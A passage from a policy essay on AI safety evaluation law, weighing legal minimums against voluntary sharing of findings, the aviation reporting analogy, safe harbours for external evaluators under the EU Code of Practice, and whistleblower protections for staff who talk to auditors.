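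Supporters of a legal floor reply that it removes the disadvantage of sharing first. In the earlier two-company example, a developer with a damaging finding stayed only if its rival kept sharing. A legal penalty of 15 would keep it in the arrangement either way, because it would then accept damage of up to 31 even with no pressure from the rival. But if compulsory sharing earns less public credit, and the gain from each round falls from 4 to 3, that limit drops to 27, and the developer would rather pay the penalty than accept damage of 30. The penalty would have to be at least 18 to keep it sharing. So the objection and the reply can both be right, and a weak law could even reduce sharing.

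Some developers seem to see an advantage in common rules. OpenAI has endorsed the similar laws of California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A company that already pays for outside assessment loses little if its rivals must do the same. But OpenAI may also prefer these fairly light laws to something stricter, so its endorsement is only modest evidence that it sees an advantage in common rules.

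Aviation is better evidence that a legal minimum need not end voluntary sharing. Airlines cannot refuse an FAA inspection or an accident investigation, yet pilots have sent NASA voluntary reports for fifty years because reporting gives them some protection from punishment. An AI law could copy this by making a basic evaluation compulsory and rewarding developers that go further. For example, it might reduce the fine for a fault that the developer's own evaluators found and the developer promptly fixed. The law would have to penalise withholding evidence more heavily than bad results, or companies would have a reason to hide their worst problems from evaluators.

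A legal minimum would probably help most with developers that share little now, because a compulsory audit would at least bring in an outside auditor. It would make less difference at Anthropic, which already gives METR more than any current law requires.

### Safe harbours for evaluators and staff

A different kind of law protects evaluators. An evaluator who tries to make a model misbehave may break the developer's terms of use, and in some cases could face a claim under anti-hacking laws. A safe harbour is a promise, by statute or by contract, that an evaluator who acts in good faith and follows certain rules will not be sued or lose their account for this testing. The American cyber-threat law gave similar protection to companies that shared data.

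Signatories to the EU Code of Practice promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for their tests or publications. To qualify, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse users' data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat, and they must follow the company's procedure for disclosing flaws. That procedure generally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. The time limit may matter more than the protection from lawsuits to an evaluator who has had to negotiate publication rights with each developer.

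This promise not to punish researchers helps only those who already have some access. A researcher with an ordinary paid account can test a public model's safeguards with less fear of losing the account, but can't obtain a helpful-only version, training logs or an unreleased model, because the promise doesn't oblige the developer to provide them. The Code separately commits signatories to give some evaluators free access to their models, including versions with few safeguards, but each signatory chooses among the applicants.

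Embedded evaluators have less need of protection from lawsuits, since their contracts already permit the work. They are more likely to lose the next contract than to be sued. A ban on retaliation could in theory cover a refusal to renew, but the developer could say that its priorities had changed or that it had found a better evaluator, and the evaluator would struggle to disprove this. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. This might persuade more organisations to do the work, but it would not stop an unhappy client from dropping them, and it would remove one of their reasons to be careful.

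The staff who talk to evaluators are in a weaker position than the evaluators. Illinois forbids developers to punish certain safety employees who report serious dangers or violations to the state, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with the authority to act. Outside auditors are not on that list, although other whistleblower laws may apply. An engineer who told an auditor about a disabled monitor might therefore have less protection than one who told the attorney general. California lets employees sue over retaliation, whereas only the attorney general can enforce Illinois' act, according to WSGR Data Advisor. Adding auditors and evaluators to the list would be a small amendment, and after OpenAI's dismissals it might encourage candid interviews more than a larger fine would.
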